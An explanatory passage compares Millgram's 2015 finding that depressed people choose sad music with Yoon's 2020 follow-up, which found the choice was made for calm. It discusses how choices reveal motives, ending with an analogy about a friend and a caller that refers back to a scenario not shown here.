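Yael Millgram and her colleagues seemed to have found people who did aim at sadness. In a study published in 2015, 62% of depressed participants chose to listen to a sad piece of music, compared with 24% of the others. In related experiments, depressed people were more likely to choose to look at sad pictures again, and to use a technique for managing emotions to strengthen their reaction to such pictures. They suggested that depression may affect which emotions people aim for, as well as how good they are at reaching them.

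In a study published in 2020, Sunkyung Yoon and her colleagues repeated the music experiment with 76 female students, half of whom had depression. The depressed students again chose sad music more often. This time the researchers asked them why, and most of those who had chosen it said it was calming or relaxing. The depressed students also tended to feel happier and less sad after the researchers played them sad pieces.

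Both teams observed the same choice. The first interpretation also depended on assuming that sad music would make depressed people sadder and that they chose it for that effect. Yoon's results count against both assumptions. In general, choosing something shows that a person wants its usual effect only if it has that effect on her, she expects it to, and she wouldn't have chosen it otherwise.

The correction is based on a small sample with no men. It also relies on the students' own accounts of their reasons, which could be wrong, although the change in their moods supports what they said. A wish for calm doesn't obviously explain why depressed people in Millgram's research chose to react more strongly to sad pictures, so some of them may have wanted to feel sad, perhaps because it felt familiar or fitted how they saw themselves.

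The friend would make the same mistake if she took the caller's return to a contemptuous man as proof that the caller wants to feel worthless. A voice the caller has known for years may calm her after a lonely evening, even when it is unkind. The friend could ask her how she feels just before she dials, what she expects the call to do for her, and how she feels when it ends.
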